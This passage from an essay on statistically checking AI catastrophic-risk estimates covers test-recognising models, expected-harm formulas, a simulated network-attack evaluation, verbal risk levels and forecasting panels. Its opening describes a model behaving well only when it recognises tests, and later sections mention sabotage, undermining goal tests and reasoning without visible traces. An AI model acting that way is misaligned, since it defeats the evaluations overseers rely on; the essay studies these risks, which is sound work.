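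A model that recognises tests violates the assumption more seriously. xAI's 2025 framework warns that a system may change its behaviour, intentionally or not, if it can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 1% of real uses, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Its harm rate in testing is then only 0.1%. A run of 299 trials without harm, which should rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, would occur 74% of the time. If the model recognises every test, it always passes, however many trials are run.

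Kaur also argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, the results of different kinds of test all reflect that strategy, and combining them can't reveal more about the model's safety than the strategy itself does. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of the model recognizing tests, but it provides evidence only after people have been exposed to the risk.

### Modelled probabilities and expected harm

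For harms too rare to count, researchers can calculate a figure from a model, as nuclear engineers do for core damage. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common minimum thresholds for all companies. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm per year. For each route to harm, this is

N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm per success. For example, 1,000 attacks a year with a 2% chance of success and $5 million of damage each give an expected harm of $100 million. If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the chance of success to 3%, expected harm rises to $300 million, so AI adds $200 million.

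Anterola and colleagues apply this to a cyber-capable model and compare the result with $1 billion, a damage figure California's AI safety law uses to define catastrophic risk. They calculate that the company would have to cut effective access to 1.5% of what a public service would give, which implies that the model would add about $67 billion of harm a year with public access. They describe their inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. They found the evidence too thin to propose a number for biological weapons.

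If such an estimate were near the limit, outcomes could hardly show it to be wrong. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of about $500 billion for the world's annual cyber damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion is 0.2% of the central figure, so nobody could detect it in the annual total. Errors in the three inputs also multiply. If each input could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27.

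Testers can check some inputs separately. One source of evidence about P is a test in which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The proposed threshold for extra safeguards is a completion rate distinguishable from zero, with the number of runs and the computing budget fixed in advance. One completed attack is enough to meet it, because a model with no chance of completing the attack never would. Two models had met this threshold: GPT-5.5, which completed 2 of 10 runs, and Claude Mythos Preview, which completed 6 of 10.

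Anterola and colleagues list three earlier models, which completed none of their 10 or 15 runs, as having a success rate below 5%, but the data don't establish that. A model with a 26% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, and a model with an 18% success rate has about the same chance of failing 15 times in a row. Showing by the same standard that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a success. The simulation is also only a proxy for attacks on real companies.

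In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) suggest using Bayesian networks to combine different kinds of evidence. A network represents each factor, such as how convincing a phishing email is, and specifies how its probabilities depend on the states of the factors that influence it. When analysts get new evidence about one factor, they can update the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues work through a phishing example but don't propose a single limit. They argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even under uncertainty, so that people can see when a model is approaching one.

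A network also lets testers check more than the final number. For example, they can compare a forecast that 20% of recipients will open a certain email with the share who open it. But every factor may pass its test even though the links between factors are wrong, as in the example of the leaked password.

### Verbal levels

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states its overall conclusions in words. The summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives these levels:

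| Risk | Level |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
| AI helps people make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps people make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its level for misalignment risk, the risk from models that pursue unintended goals, from "very low" to "low".

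A tester cannot calculate a p-value for a level like "very low" without a numerical range, so no count of outcomes can reject it. If "very low" means at most 1 in 10,000 a year, a catastrophe in the first year would clearly reject it. If it means at most 1 in 10, the same event would have a p-value of up to 0.10, which would not be enough to reject it at the 5% level. A company could choose between these meanings after the event. Similarly, the move from "very low" to "low" shows that Anthropic is more worried, but not whether its estimate rose by half or a hundredfold.

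Defining the levels would solve only part of the problem. If "very low" meant less than 1 in 1,000 a year, a single catastrophe would contradict a "very low" estimate, but confirming the estimate from outcomes alone would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

Outsiders can still test the reasons behind a verbal level. Anthropic's case on sabotage includes claims that Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous, consistent goals of its own, that it could not have undermined the tests of its goals, and that it has limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace. An experiment could contradict any of these claims. Readers would then have good reason to doubt the level, though they still couldn't calculate how much it should change.

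The best argument for a numerical limit is that a company that continues to deploy a model has in effect accepted some level of risk. Stelling and colleagues argue that without an explicit tolerance, outsiders have to infer that level from the company's safeguards. They add that a published tolerance lets people see when a company later weakens its standards. But an invented number could seem more precise than it is, so a company should also publish its range and its reasons.

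### What short-term questions say about forecasts of catastrophe

Regulators could ask a panel of forecasters for the missing numbers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a large tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was about 2% among superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, and 12% among AI experts.

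The absence of such a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence of which group is right. If each group's risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, four years without a catastrophe favour the superforecasters by about 1.005 to 1. Even if the rest of the century passes without one, the ratio will only reach about 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the experts by almost 6 to 1, but that evidence would come too late for the forecast to be useful.

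Some of the tournament's short-term questions have resolved, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two AI systems did so in July 2025. A test at the 5% level would reject the superforecasters' forecast but not the experts', although choosing this question because of its outcome raises the chance of a false alarm. In a later analysis of the resolved questions, the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. It found no clear link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

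These results give some reason to distrust forecasts that depend on slow progress, but they provide much less evidence about the later steps to a catastrophe. Two people who agree on how fast AI will improve can still disagree about whether advanced systems will escape control, and mathematics competitions won't settle that disagreement.

Such forecasts may still be worth using, because governments have to decide how much to spend on safety before the evidence is complete, and doing nothing also means assuming that the risk is small. A panel's numbers make those assumptions explicit, and its members can at least show on other questions that they respond to evidence and aren't consistently overconfident.

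In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They see no suitable group of past events from which to calculate a frequency, and no well-tested theory like the one used to estimate the probability of asteroid impacts. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill with very rare events. They recommend that governments prefer measures that make sense whatever the probability is.

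Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about skill is consistent with the arithmetic of rare events, since rejecting forecasts of 1% as too high takes at least 299 resolved questions. The argument is a strong objection to treating a panel's estimate as proof that a system meets a limit, but a weaker objection to using the estimates to rank risks or to show how far informed people disagree. Their alternative also has a shortcoming, because some safety measures are so expensive that whether they make sense depends on the size of the risk.

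### Acting on the highest surviving estimate

When experts disagree, a regulator can list their estimates and act on the highest one that the data have not rejected. If one of the estimates is right, this gives an upper bound on the true probability with at least 95% confidence, as with the engineers' forecasts for valves.

The method fails when members forecast only catastrophes. A few years without a catastrophe are not enough evidence to reject any plausible estimate, so the highest surviving estimate is the highest one in the set, and a single member who says 90% would decide the policy. The regulator should therefore fix the membership in advance and require each member to forecast more common events as well, using the same model of the risk.

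Suppose three teams each predict the number of serious AI incidents next year and the annual chance of a catastrophe. Seven incidents occur. The third column is calculated assuming that incidents are independent and that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

| Team | Expected incidents | Chance of a count at least as far from expected as 7, in the same direction | Annual chance of a catastrophe | Two-sided 5% test |
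|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5% | 0.01% | Rejected |
| B | 6 | 39% | 0.1% | Survives |
| C | 15 | 1.8% | 1% | Rejected |

Only team B's forecast remains, so the regulator uses that forecast's annual chance of 0.1%. A system would fail if its limit were 0.05% and pass if its limit were 0.2%.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an AI system check each proposed action before taking it. The system doesn't know which hypothesis about the world is true, so it searches for hypotheses that are plausible given the data and predict a high probability of harm. It rejects the action if that probability is too high.

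In a simplified version, each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' theorem updates as data arrive. The system keeps every hypothesis whose updated probability is above a cut-off. The inverse of the true hypothesis's probability behaves like the wealth of a skeptic who bets against it. With three equally likely hypotheses, this inverse starts at 3. By Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching 60 is at most 3/60, or 5%. So if the cut-off is 1/60, the system has at least a 95% chance of never discarding the true hypothesis.

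For the three teams, the updated probabilities after seven incidents are about 2% for A, 91% for B and 7% for C. All are above 1/60, so the cautious estimate is team C's 1%, ten times the figure from the separate tests. The Bayesian rule discards a hypothesis only if other hypotheses fit the data much better. However, its guarantee is weaker if the true hypothesis has a low prior probability. With the same 1/60 cut-off, lowering that prior from 1/3 to 1/30 reduces the guaranteed chance of keeping the true hypothesis from 95% to 50%.

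Both methods assume that the set contains the truth, but they behave differently when it doesn't. Suppose 40 incidents occur. The separate tests reject all three teams, so there is no upper bound, and a cautious regulator would treat the system as not shown to be safe. The Bayesian probabilities always add up to 100%, so almost all of the probability goes to team C, whose forecast of 15 incidents is the least bad. Team C's estimate of 1% then remains in use, with no sign of a problem unless someone also tests whether its forecast fits the data.

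Neither method would detect an error about the final step. Team B may be right that about six incidents happen each year but wrong about how often an incident turns into a catastrophe. If the true annual chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the regulator's bound from the separate tests is 20 times too low, and team B will keep passing tests based on incidents. Asking the teams to forecast near misses would reduce this problem, because near misses share more of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, but estimates for the remaining steps would still depend on the teams' models alone.
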